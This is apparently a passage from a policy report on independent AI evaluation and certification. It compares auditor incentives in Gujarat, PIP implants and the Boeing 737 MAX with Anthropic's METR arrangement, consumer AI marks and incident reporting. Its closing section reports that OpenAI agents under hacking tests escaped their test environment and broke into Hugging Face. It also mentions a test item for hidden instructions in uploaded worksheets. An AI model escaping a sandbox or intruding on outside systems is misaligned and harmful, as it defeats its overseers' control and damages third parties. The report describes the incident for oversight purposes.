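- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent agencies repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements.
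- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Repeat measurements also showed that auditors under the old system often reported emissions as lower than they were. According to University of Chicago Urban Labs, auditors and recheckers used the same technology and standard procedures, so differences in equipment can't explain much of the gap between their readings. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, but that should produce errors in both directions. Instead, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, while true emissions were typically higher. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust that comes out of chimneys, when 59% actually did.

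Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the new system changed auditors' behaviour, and that the researchers hadn't simply drawn a more honest group.

The plants then cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. This matters more to a safety regulator than the improvement in reporting, since accurate reports alone don't protect anybody. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to close, which gave the worst polluters a reason to fear an accurate report.

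3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, reported that the regulator was changing its rules to make audits independent.

### What may not carry over to AI

The experiment tested several changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment meant that auditors no longer risked losing a client over a harsh report, and rechecks made false reports more likely to be caught. Either change might have worked alone, or both might have been necessary. The researchers also set the fixed fee high enough to pay for proper measurements, so some of the improvement may have come from auditors being able to afford them. The bonus started for all the treated plants' auditors at once, so its effect is hard to separate from that of a year's experience.

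A government that copies only the cheapest part therefore can't count on the 80% figure. If it has to choose, rechecks seem the safest part to keep, because they discourage leniency even where companies still pick their auditors.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to assign them at random. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and few organisations can examine them. If four auditors are qualified and two have conflicts of interest, a random draw can only choose between the other two, which is little different from appointing one directly.

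AI evaluations are also harder to recheck than pollution readings. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, but an AI developer may have replaced the model before a second evaluator arrives, so the developer would have to keep the version that the first evaluator tested. Two competent evaluators may still disagree because one worked harder to bring out the model's abilities. No instrument can measure whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and where the law sets no limit, it is unclear what would count as a false report of compliance. A bonus for agreeing with the recheckers could also penalise an evaluator who noticed something they missed.

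The Gujarat design fits ordinary AI products better because there are many of them and a second laboratory can rerun their tests, such as one that measures how often an email assistant leaks private data.

### A certifier that never tested the implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants that roughly 300,000 women received. For about a decade it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The implants carried the CE mark, which the EU requires on medical devices. PIP could use the mark because TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier it had hired, had approved its quality system.

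TÜV Rheinland's inspectors visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors checked procedures but did not test the implants or examine the purchasing records, where they could have seen that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. The French regulator uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

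European law had not clearly required more. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although it had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable, until appeal courts found in 2021 that it had been negligent. A penalty that comes eleven years late is unlikely to make certifiers inspect more thoroughly.

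The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, requires certifiers to make a surprise visit at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. As a general rule, a lead auditor may not examine the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Experts from the European Commission and other member states now help national authorities examine the certifiers.

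These reforms address what went wrong at PIP, but they also left too few certifiers to handle the work. In 2023 the EU had to give makers of older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply. AI has even fewer qualified auditors, so a government that introduced every safeguard at once could create a backlog of audits.

PIP's deception would be easier to repeat with software. A company could pass an audit of its procedures and then quietly put a cheaper model behind its product. Auditors should check the server logs showing which model version answered customers, just as they would check PIP's purchasing records. They should also buy the product under an ordinary customer's name and test what they get.

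### A regulator that relied on the manufacturer

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, who were paid by Boeing but approved designs on the FAA's behalf. This was legal and long established, because the agency has never had enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

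Both crashes involved flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. During development, Boeing let the software move the tail about four times as far as originally planned, but did not submit certification documents to the FAA describing the change. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who acted for the FAA reported possible undue pressure.

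In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf. Companies that interfere with those employees face fines. The law also restricts delegation of critical design features until the FAA has reviewed them. But in February 2024, an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing's structure still left room for retaliation against those employees.

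Frontier AI regulators will also be tempted to delegate, because the companies employ most of the people who understand the models. Delegating routine tests may be unavoidable. But the FAA's engineers had an outdated description of the 737 MAX, and independent AI evaluators could end up in much the same position. This suggests that companies should also have to tell the outside examiner about every significant change after a test, including a weaker safeguard or a new tool that the model can use.

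### The dispute over Anthropic's evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared the plan to placing supervisors inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, had started work. The company said it could not publish all the relevant information because some was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it would show outsiders the evidence and let them publish their conclusions.

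Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team has six researchers. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data or details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

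SE Gyges (2026) had already argued in September, in the newsletter *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR was not a meaningful check because it had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The newsletter quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The newsletter suggested that an accountant with comparable personal ties would probably have to step aside.

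METR depends less on Anthropic for money than a commercial auditor would. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no funding from AI companies or donations from frontier companies' employees, though it makes significant use of free access to the companies' models. It has also published unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR published its original review, an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and an account of the differences.

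This record is good evidence against the claim that METR just tells Anthropic what it wants to hear. The objection about authority still stands, because Anthropic chose to tolerate that criticism and could be less tolerant of the next report.

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) with redactions by Anthropic. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

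The stated reason is plausible, and the table is much better than silent deletion. But METR noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when outside readers would be most useful. METR also wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in this assessment. That is broader than the categories Anthropic described in October, although the two statements may refer to different agreements.

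In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, published on the legal site Just Security, Nossel (2026) drew on experience as a member of Meta's Oversight Board to assess what effective AI oversight would need. In October, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, on the same site, whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

A trust funds the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its platforms. Meta initially put in $130 million that it can't take back, so board members can rule against the company without losing their pay. Meta still decides whether to follow the board's wider policy recommendations. A trust would protect AI evaluators' pay in the same way, but it wouldn't stop a developer from ending their access.

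### Terms for evaluators inside companies

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out more detailed demands. The open letter has more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Several work for evaluation organisations, which would gain business from the proposal, but the conditions would also restrict those organisations. Anthropic's arrangement with METR meets some of the conditions.

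| Condition in the letter | Anthropic's arrangement with METR |
|---|---|
| No ownership by developers, no other significant business with them and no pay that depends on findings | Largely met; METR uses free model access |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Partly met; SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluators, and Anthropic is talking to others |
| Publication of findings and evidence, with limited redactions | Partly met; Anthropic has no veto but removed much of the key evidence in November |
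| Protection from retaliation | Donations protect METR's income, but nothing outside Anthropic's control guarantees its access |
| The same access as comparable senior staff | Roughly met, on Anthropic's description |

Accenture's role fits the first condition less well. In December 2025, the consulting firm and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Anthropic's model Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture employees. A ban on advising exists because outsiders can't see how well a firm keeps its evaluators apart from its salespeople. Accenture may be able to do this, as accounting firms claimed to do before Enron, but Anthropic should at least publish the size of the commercial relationship next to Accenture's findings.

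Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, noted questions about evaluators' independence and the state of their science as Anthropic and OpenAI expanded evaluation work.

Banking is a useful comparison mainly because it differs from AI auditing. Bank examiners have legal authority, so a bank can't ask them to leave after a bad report. Fees from banks fund one of the main American supervisors, which suggests that companies can acceptably pay for their own examinations if they don't control the payment. Letting companies choose their supervisor can still do damage. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to a supervisor with a reputation for leniency, which Congress abolished after the financial crisis.

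People who move between developers and evaluators create a subtler conflict of interest. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year may hesitate to criticise it, and one who has just left a developer may be judging former colleagues' work or their own. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, disclosure of financial relationships, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. California's AB 1405 covers recent employees of the client but lets an auditor take a job there as soon as the audit ends.

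A long ban on moving to other jobs would deter some good people from becoming evaluators, in a field that already has few experts. A one-year wait for those who lead an assessment, with public disclosure for everyone else, seems a reasonable compromise. Rotation should apply to the lead evaluator before the whole organisation, because a new team could need months to learn a developer's internal systems.

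### California's payment rule

SB 813 lets a company pay its independent verification organisation (IVO) at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This safeguard is weak compared with what worked in Gujarat, because it bans an explicit reward for a clean report but still lets the company hire a different IVO the next year. Gujarat's old system gave plants the same choice, even though its regulator also had to approve the auditors.

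The reference to market rates may not help much either. If most buyers want a report to show customers and few want a thorough examination, the market rate will tend to cover only the report.

Results may be better in California. Audits under SB 813 are voluntary, and some companies will buy them to find faults. Courts can also closely examine an audit that a company offers as evidence. But companies can also hire an IVO for publicity, and courts will see only the audits that end up in lawsuits.

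When the state agency sets its criteria for IVOs, it could improve the rule by making random rechecks a condition of designation, requiring each IVO to report how much of its income comes from each client, and asking whether any client left after a bad report. A central fund would probably need a new law, since SB 813 expressly allows the audited company to pay. Any such law should permit bonuses for accurate findings, whether or not the company liked them.

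A public body could keep a short list of qualified evaluators, exclude those with conflicts of interest, and appoint one to each frontier developer for a fixed term of perhaps three years. Developers would pay a levy but couldn't dismiss their evaluator. They could object to an appointment only on stated grounds, such as security. A second evaluator would repeat a random selection of the tests on a preserved copy of the model. The public body would receive the unredacted report, so it could judge whether the redactions hid anything important.

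Connecticut could test how well the Gujarat results transfer to ordinary AI products by assigning auditors at random to some companies in its pilot, letting the others choose their own, and having a second laboratory recheck both groups. The pilot would have no more than five auditing organisations, so it might detect only a large difference between the groups, but the difference in Gujarat was large.

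## Designing a consumer mark

Few people who use an AI product will read an auditor's report. A consumer mark is a label or seal that shows a certifier has checked the product, and a parent choosing an app can take it in at a glance. Its designers have to decide what to certify, against which standard, for which users and for how long, and what would end the certification early.

### What to certify

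A certificate can cover a model, a product built on the model, or the company behind the product. A consumer mark should normally cover the product, because that is what people use.

A chatbot consists of a model plus the company's standing instructions, content filters, search tools, memory and settings. Two companies can rent the same model and sell products that behave differently. One might give the model a current database and block risky topics, while the other sends every question directly to the model.

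In November 2026, for example, NPR reported on a nonprofit's test of chatbots' answers about voting. Anthropic said that some of its safeguards may have been inactive in its developer interface, which programmers use to build Claude into their own software, but the nonprofit reported comparable results on the web.

Anthropic raised a fair question about method, although the web results suggest that the interface accounted for little of the problem. The same point should worry companies that build on Claude, because if the developer interface can lack safeguards that Anthropic's app has, a good result for the app doesn't certify their products.

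Many correct answers about voting also depend on parts of the product outside the model. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that registration deadlines, postal-vote procedures and polling places differ among thousands of local jurisdictions and change between elections. A model that learned last year's deadline needs a reliable way to look up this year's. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) assessed six leading models partly on whether their answers were clear, complete and up to date. Those results can help a company choose a model, but someone still has to test the finished service.

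Certifiers can reuse some model-level results. Similarly, a kettle maker can save some testing by buying a certified switch, but the certifier still tests the kettle with the switch inside.

### The standard and the users

A mark needs a published standard with a few requirements that matter to buyers and that a laboratory can measure. "Responsible" and "trustworthy" meet neither condition. A laboratory can measure whether a product "gives correct answers to at least 95% of secondary-school maths questions", and a parent can understand that requirement.

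The organisation that owns the mark should not sell the products that carry it. Under American trademark law, someone harmed by a certification mark can ask for its cancellation if the owner makes or markets the certified goods, or discriminates against a producer who meets the standard.

The certificate also has to state which users it covers, because an answer that is harmless to an adult may be dangerous to a child. In September 2025, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, rated the under-13 and teenage versions of Google's Gemini separately from the adult product. It rated both versions high risk, partly because they seemed to be the adult product with safety features added.

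What people ask can also change. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that, in one week, about 0.51% of US conversations on the company's consumer app were specifically about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported a share of more than 5% on Election Day. People were also much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. A certifier that sampled ordinary use in September would have seen few of these conversations, so the test plan should include seasonal and unusual uses that could do serious harm.

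### How long it lasts and what ends it

A chatbot can change overnight, unlike a kettle, whose design can stay the same for years. A one-year certificate seems reasonable for most AI products if the certifier also runs shorter tests every few months and after any important change.

The certifier has to actually carry out these rechecks. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, told the public that it rechecked its members every year. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these rechecks between 2006 and 2013. A public register with the date of each product's last test would have made the missed rechecks easier to notice.

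The scheme's rules should list in advance what suspends or ends a certificate:

- the company changes the model, instructions, tools or intended users without telling the certifier
- the product fails a retest and the company doesn't fix it by a set date
- the company refuses access or conceals a serious fault
- the test or standard expires without a replacement

A mark printed on a kettle stays there after the certifier withdraws certification. An app can load the mark as an image from the certifier's server, so the certifier can change it within minutes. A boxed toy can carry a code that links to the register, although many shoppers won't scan it.

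### Existing schemes

Most certificates available in late 2026 are for companies buying software rather than for consumers. The table includes a few schemes for related products.

| Scheme | What it examines | Rechecks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent | Technical tests every quarter, audit every year | Operating |
| SOC 2 examination paired with AIUC-1 | The supplier's general controls and a particular agent | AIUC-1 part as above | Announced October 2026 |
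| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Yearly surveillance, renewal every three years | Operating |
| AI Verify, Singapore | An AI system, against a testing framework | Company decides | Operating; produces a report, not a pass |
| Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, Singapore | Security of connected devices | Label lasts up to three years | Operating |
| Safety labels for generative AI apps, Singapore | Testing, risks and data use | Not specified at announcement | Announced July 2024 |
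| Common Sense Media ratings | AI products used by children and teenagers | Reviewer decides | Operating |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Security of wireless connected devices | Depends on the programme's rules | Launched January 2025; FCC still finalising implementation in April 2026 |

#### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

In 2025, the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, describes it in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

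Schellman, the scheme's first authorised auditor, reports in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that most companies complete the process in four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps, helps the company fix them, and then runs adversarial tests on the agent for faults such as invented answers, leaked data and unsafe use of tools. The auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. AIUC therefore tests products that it has helped to improve. Zeltser adds that AIUC also accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents, so the conflicts of interest that affect other certifiers apply here too.

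AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. That gives them a reason to test well for those losses, but less reason to look for harms that no policy covers.

KPMG (2026) announced in August that its business-analysis agent had earned AIUC-1 certification after more than 900 technical tests. In *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, Bramwell (2026) reported in November that BlackLine's financial software had also been certified. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists certificates in a public registry, and its *STAR Registry Listing for Fieldguide, Inc* describes AIUC-1 as covering a specific system or product. These are all business products, so the uptake gives little idea of how a consumer version would do.

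A SOC 2 examination is an accountant's report on a service company's controls, such as limits on who can access customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets its criteria. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported the institute's partnership with AIUC in October. The partnership makes sense because a well-behaved agent can still run on a badly protected server. But the SOC 2 criteria may soon change. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) invites comments on new criteria until 15 January 2027.

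A buyer should ask which agent, tools and model version the certificate covers, and ask to see the latest quarterly results. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the seller chooses what to submit. Documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls.

#### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 has a more established certification system. Sensiba, an American auditing firm, says the national accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024. The price of an audit depends largely on how many days it takes, which usually rises with the organisation's size and complexity.

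The certificate covers only management processes, so a company could hold one and still release a version of its homework chatbot that is bad at fractions. The company may mention the certificate to investors or school purchasing staff, but parents could easily misread it if it appeared on the chatbot's welcome screen.

#### Singapore

Singapore separates testing from labelling. The government's AI Verify framework, launched in 2022, gives companies free software and a common way to report tests of qualities such as fairness and robustness. The results do not guarantee that a system is safe. A 2025 pilot paired companies that use AI with specialist testers, who examined finished applications. This is good preparation for a product mark.

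Singapore's device label is much closer to a consumer mark. The Cyber Security Agency introduced it in 2020 with four levels. The first two rely mainly on the manufacturer's declarations, while the upper two require laboratory testing. The label is valid for as long as the manufacturer supplies security updates, up to three years, so it doesn't outlast that protection.

In July 2024, Singapore's digital minister announced plans for safety labels on generative AI apps, comparing them to the labels on medicines. The labels would explain how an app uses data, what its risks are and how its maker tested it. They would inform users without certifying that the app is good enough. To serve as certificates, they would need a standard and a pass mark.

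#### Ratings and toys

Common Sense Media rates products whether or not their makers agree, so companies can't avoid a bad rating by not applying, as they could with a voluntary certificate. In April 2025 the organization judged several companion chatbots, which imitate friends or partners, to be unacceptably risky for under-18s. But an outside reviewer can't see every safeguard or tell when the company has replaced the model.

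AI toys can already carry safety marks, but these often cover risks other than the AI itself. Ordinary toy tests check for choking hazards, flammable materials and toxic metals. Some AI toys have carried the privacy seal of the kidSAFE programme, which mainly covers children's online safety and data.

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that an AI teddy bear called Kumma had discussed sexual topics and told testers where to find knives and matches. The bear used an OpenAI model. Its maker suspended sales and OpenAI cut off its access, but the bear was back on sale within weeks. A mark for AI toys should require long test conversations in a child's language as well as the usual physical tests, and name the model so that a later change is visible.

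#### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The White House (2025) launched the Cyber Trust Mark in January 2025 as a voluntary label for devices such as baby monitors and home security systems. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had conditionally approved 11 companies to administer it, with UL Solutions as lead administrator.

The programme then lost two of its administrators. According to an FCC notice, one withdrew in August 2025, and UL Solutions wrote in December to withdraw as leader. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) connects UL's departure with the FCC chairman's inquiry into the company's links to China. The FCC (2026) chose the ioXt Alliance as the new leader on 13 April.

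A mark that depends on a single lead administrator can stall if that administrator leaves, so its designer should name a replacement in advance. The Cyber Trust Mark concerns a device's cybersecurity, but a talking toy could be secure against hackers and still give a child bad advice.

Broadband Breakfast compares the mark to Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances. Energy Star once relied heavily on manufacturers' own claims, which left it open to fraud. In 2010, Congress's auditors submitted 20 invented products and obtained certification for 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. Energy Star later required independent certification.

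### Do marks change behaviour?

The best-known evidence comes from restaurants in Los Angeles County. In 1998 the county introduced hygiene grades of A, B or C for restaurants to display. Individual cities made display compulsory at different times, so Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie could compare places before and after the change (*The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, 2003).

Inspection scores improved, and customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. Jin and Leslie estimated that revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Scores might have improved just because inspectors marked more generously, so the economists also looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness and found that they fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

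Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) cast serious doubt on the health result when they re-examined it with more hospital data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They attributed the apparent benefit to a salmonella outbreak that had raised illness in southern California before grading began, and found no convincing evidence that grading had reduced illness. The grades may still have influenced customers, but the original study doesn't justify promising that an AI mark will reduce harm by 20%.

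Researchers have run several experiments on security labels for connected devices:

| Study | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), *The Impact of IoT Security Labelling on Consumer Product Choice and Willingness to Pay* | 3,000 people in Britain chose between hypothetical devices | People preferred devices with a label, except one that implied weak security |
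| Morgner, Mai and colleagues (2020), *Security Update Labels* | 1,466 people compared products with different features | The guaranteed period of security updates accounted for 8–35% of the influence on choice |
| Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2023), *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* | 180 people took part in a purchasing experiment with real financial incentives | People would pay more for better privacy and security |

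The first two experiments measured what people said they would choose, which is weaker evidence than what they actually buy. The third avoided that problem but was small. Its participants also placed the least value on multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, mainly because it is a nuisance, though security specialists would usually rank it much higher. A label can make people care about a feature without making them care about the most important one, so the certifier should set a firm minimum for essential protections and not leave them to the market.

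The finding about security updates supports printing an end date on an AI mark. People seem to use such information, especially for products they see as risky.

### When buyers read too much into a mark

Experience with medicines suggests that many consumers will misunderstand a certification mark. The US drug regulator weighs a drug's benefits against its risks when deciding whether to approve it. But when Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin surveyed 2,944 American adults for *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (2011), 39% wrongly believed the regulator approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% thought it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

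The evidence on device labels is more reassuring. Johnson and colleagues found no sign in participants' written comments that the labels had created a false sense of security. But comments in an experiment may not reveal what people do after months of using a product, and a conversational product can encourage trust in ways a thermostat can't.

Companies with bad products may also be keener to get a mark. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) compared websites' certifications with independent data on their safety, and found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Companies that customers would otherwise distrust gain the most from a mark, so if the certifier is lax, carrying its mark can be a sign that a company is less trustworthy.

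Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers might mistake a narrow assessment for a broader endorsement. The warning carries some weight because Desai's firm sells such assessments, and vague endorsements are easier to sell. The safest design puts the scope next to the logo. "Checked for maths accuracy and child safety, ages 11–15, until January 2028" takes up more room than "Certified safe AI", but a parent can tell what it covers. The scheme should test the wording on ordinary buyers and change it if many misunderstand what the mark covers.

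### A homework chatbot with a new model

Suppose a company sells a homework chatbot for pupils aged 11 to 15. It rents a model from a large developer and adds its own instructions, filters and parental controls. The chatbot earns a one-year certificate in January. In March the developer retires the model, and the company has to move to a newer one.

The January certificate covered the chatbot running the old model. The new model may be better at nearly everything, but the certifier can't know whether it is better at this job until somebody tests it.

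| Requirement | What the result depends on | Work needed in March |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in school subjects | Mainly the model | Full retest |
| Helping pupils without doing all the work | Model and instructions | Full retest |
| Safe response to a pupil who mentions self-harm | Model, filters and links to human help | Full retest, including long conversations |
| Refusing sexual content | Model and filters | Full retest |
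| Resisting hidden instructions in uploaded worksheets | Model and tools | Full retest |
| Protecting pupils' data | Storage, contracts and the model supplier | Check where the new model processes and keeps data |
| Parental controls | Ordinary software and its connection to the model | Short test that they still work |
| Handling complaints | Staff and procedures | None, unless these changed too |

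When a new model replaces the old one, the count of clean trials behind any reliability claim starts again, but the January test is still useful for comparison. Suppose the old model answered 965 of 1,000 maths questions correctly and the new one answers 955. That fall could easily be chance. Suppose also that only the old model got 40 of the questions right, and only the new one got another 30 right. On those 70 questions, there is a more than 25% chance that two equally good models would score at least ten apart.

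The tester should still read the 40 questions that the old model answered correctly and the new one did not. If most of them involve fractions, the chatbot has become worse for pupils learning fractions, even though it meets a 95% requirement overall. The company could fix that with better instructions or a calculator tool, and the tester would then run new questions as well as the old ones.

Ideally, the company keeps the old model running until the new version passes. Its contract should therefore require the developer to give notice, perhaps 60 days. The company should also rent a fixed version of the model, because the developer might otherwise update it without changing its name.

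If the old model is no longer available before the retest is complete, the certifier should suspend the mark. It might allow a few weeks' grace, with a clear notice on the register, if there is only a small doubt about the chatbot's answers on history, but not if its responses to self-harm are untested. The company could keep selling the chatbot without the mark if the law allows it.

Responsibility for telling people should follow the contracts:

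1. The model developer tells the chatbot company about the change.
2. The company tells the certifier before switching and provides the new version for testing.
3. The certifier updates the register and the live mark.
4. The company tells schools and parents, since it has their contact details.

Schools and parents should get an email only when the model changes, the mark's status changes or a certified feature gets worse. The email should include a sentence on what the change means for pupils. Minor software updates can go in the register.

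The Certification Working Group found in 2024 that AI lacked a well-developed account of who is responsible for what in a product with several suppliers. It recommended that suppliers exchange the documents needed to maintain a chain of accountability. In this example, the developer has to identify the model's version and warn of known changes in behaviour, but doesn't have to reveal how it trained the model. A certifier that can't get that information should test more thoroughly or decline to certify.

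### What a scheme should leave alone

A certifier should base its consumer mark on methods that research institutes or other independent scientists have published and that a second laboratory has reproduced, rather than inventing its own. If it devises a secret "emotional safety score" and sells certificates based on it, it will find it hard to admit later that the score was meaningless.

The objection is that official methods arrive slowly. Sensiba says that AIUC-1 changes every quarter to keep up with AI capabilities, research and incidents, and no formal standards committee is likely to match that. Private schemes can usefully try out new tests if they publish the methods and report the results as experimental, but a test should not count towards the mark until others have checked it.

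A consumer mark should not certify the absence of catastrophic risk. Nobody can run enough trials of a homework chatbot to show that its underlying model will never help with a biological weapon or escape human control. Much of that risk also depends on things outside the product, such as how the developer guards the model against theft. Parents can switch chatbots if one is bad at maths, but their choice of product won't protect the public from a disaster caused by someone else's use of the same model. That protection requires a policy body that can impose duties on the developer.

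The label should also name only the certifier that made the decision, not the research institutes, because even an accurate statement such as "Uses test methods from the AI Security Institute" would look like official approval. The technical report can credit the source of a test so that specialists can check it.

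## Handling incidents across the three bodies

No test finds every fault, so some will be discovered only when a product harms somebody. A report of that harm could show the policy body that a limit is too loose, the certifier that the product no longer qualifies for its mark, and researchers that their test missed something. These people usually work in different organisations, so the report won't reach them all unless someone is responsible for passing it on.

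### The path a report should take

Suppose the email assistant from the earlier example forwards a customer's bank statements to a stranger. The report could travel as follows:

1. The company or the customer tells one public office, which alerts the other bodies within a day and makes sure the victims know.
2. The regulator decides whether the company must switch the feature off for now.
3. The certifier decides whether to suspend the product's certificate, under the rules it published in advance.
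4. Investigators with no power to punish anyone find out why it happened and publish recommendations.
5. The policy body answers each recommendation by a deadline, and gives its reasons if it refuses.
6. The research institute writes new test emails based on the failure.

The regulator or a prosecutor decides separately whether to penalise the company. The regulator and the certifier shouldn't wait for the investigators to finish before acting. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, grounded the 737 MAX long before the final report on the second crash came out.

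Some information should stay confidential, including customers' names, the identities of employees who raise concerns, working attack methods and genuine trade secrets. The public should learn what happened, which version of the product was involved, when the company found out and what it has changed.

### How American aviation divides the work

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations. The Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules, certifies aircraft and pilots, and penalises those who break the rules. Airlines must notify the Board immediately after an accident and after certain events that hurt nobody, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls.

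The Board takes charge of the wreckage and flight recorders and can subpoena evidence. The airline, the manufacturer and the FAA send engineers to help, but they may not send lawyers or insurers, and the Board writes the conclusions.

Under its own rules, the Board does not investigate to determine blame or legal liability, because a mechanic who expects an interview to lead to a lawsuit will say as little as possible, and an investigator who only needs a culprit can stop at "pilot error" without asking why the error was so easy to make. Federal law also keeps the Board's reports out of damages suits, although lawyers can use much of the factual evidence. The FAA can still fine the airline or suspend the pilot's licence, and the FBI takes the lead if the crash looks like a deliberate crime.

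Since 1976, pilots have been able to report smaller mistakes through a separate, confidential channel run by NASA, which has no power over their licences. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

The Board began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. In June 1972 a cargo door burst open on a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, but the crew landed the plane. The Board recommended changes to the door, but the head of the FAA let the manufacturer make them voluntarily instead of ordering them. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died.

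The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 took the Board out of the department. Congress reasoned that investigators had to be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies because they might have to criticise them. The Board still couldn't order repairs, but the department now had 90 days to reply in writing to each recommendation, including any it chose not to follow.

The Board's independence has limits. The law lets a president remove members only for reasons such as neglect of duty, but President Trump dismissed the vice-chair in May 2025.

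### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Hugging Face | Detected and stopped the intrusion | Control of its own systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Announced the incident | Voluntary |
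| 29 July to 16 August | METR and Redwood Research | Examined the agents' records at OpenAI | OpenAI's invitation |
| Early August | 15 state attorneys general | Told OpenAI to preserve evidence | A letter, backed by their power to sue |
| 10 August | California emergency officials | Said the hack fell below the reporting threshold | The state's AI law, SB 53 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators | Published their reports | Voluntary |
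| 30 September | California's Attorney General | Subpoenaed OpenAI | State investigative powers |
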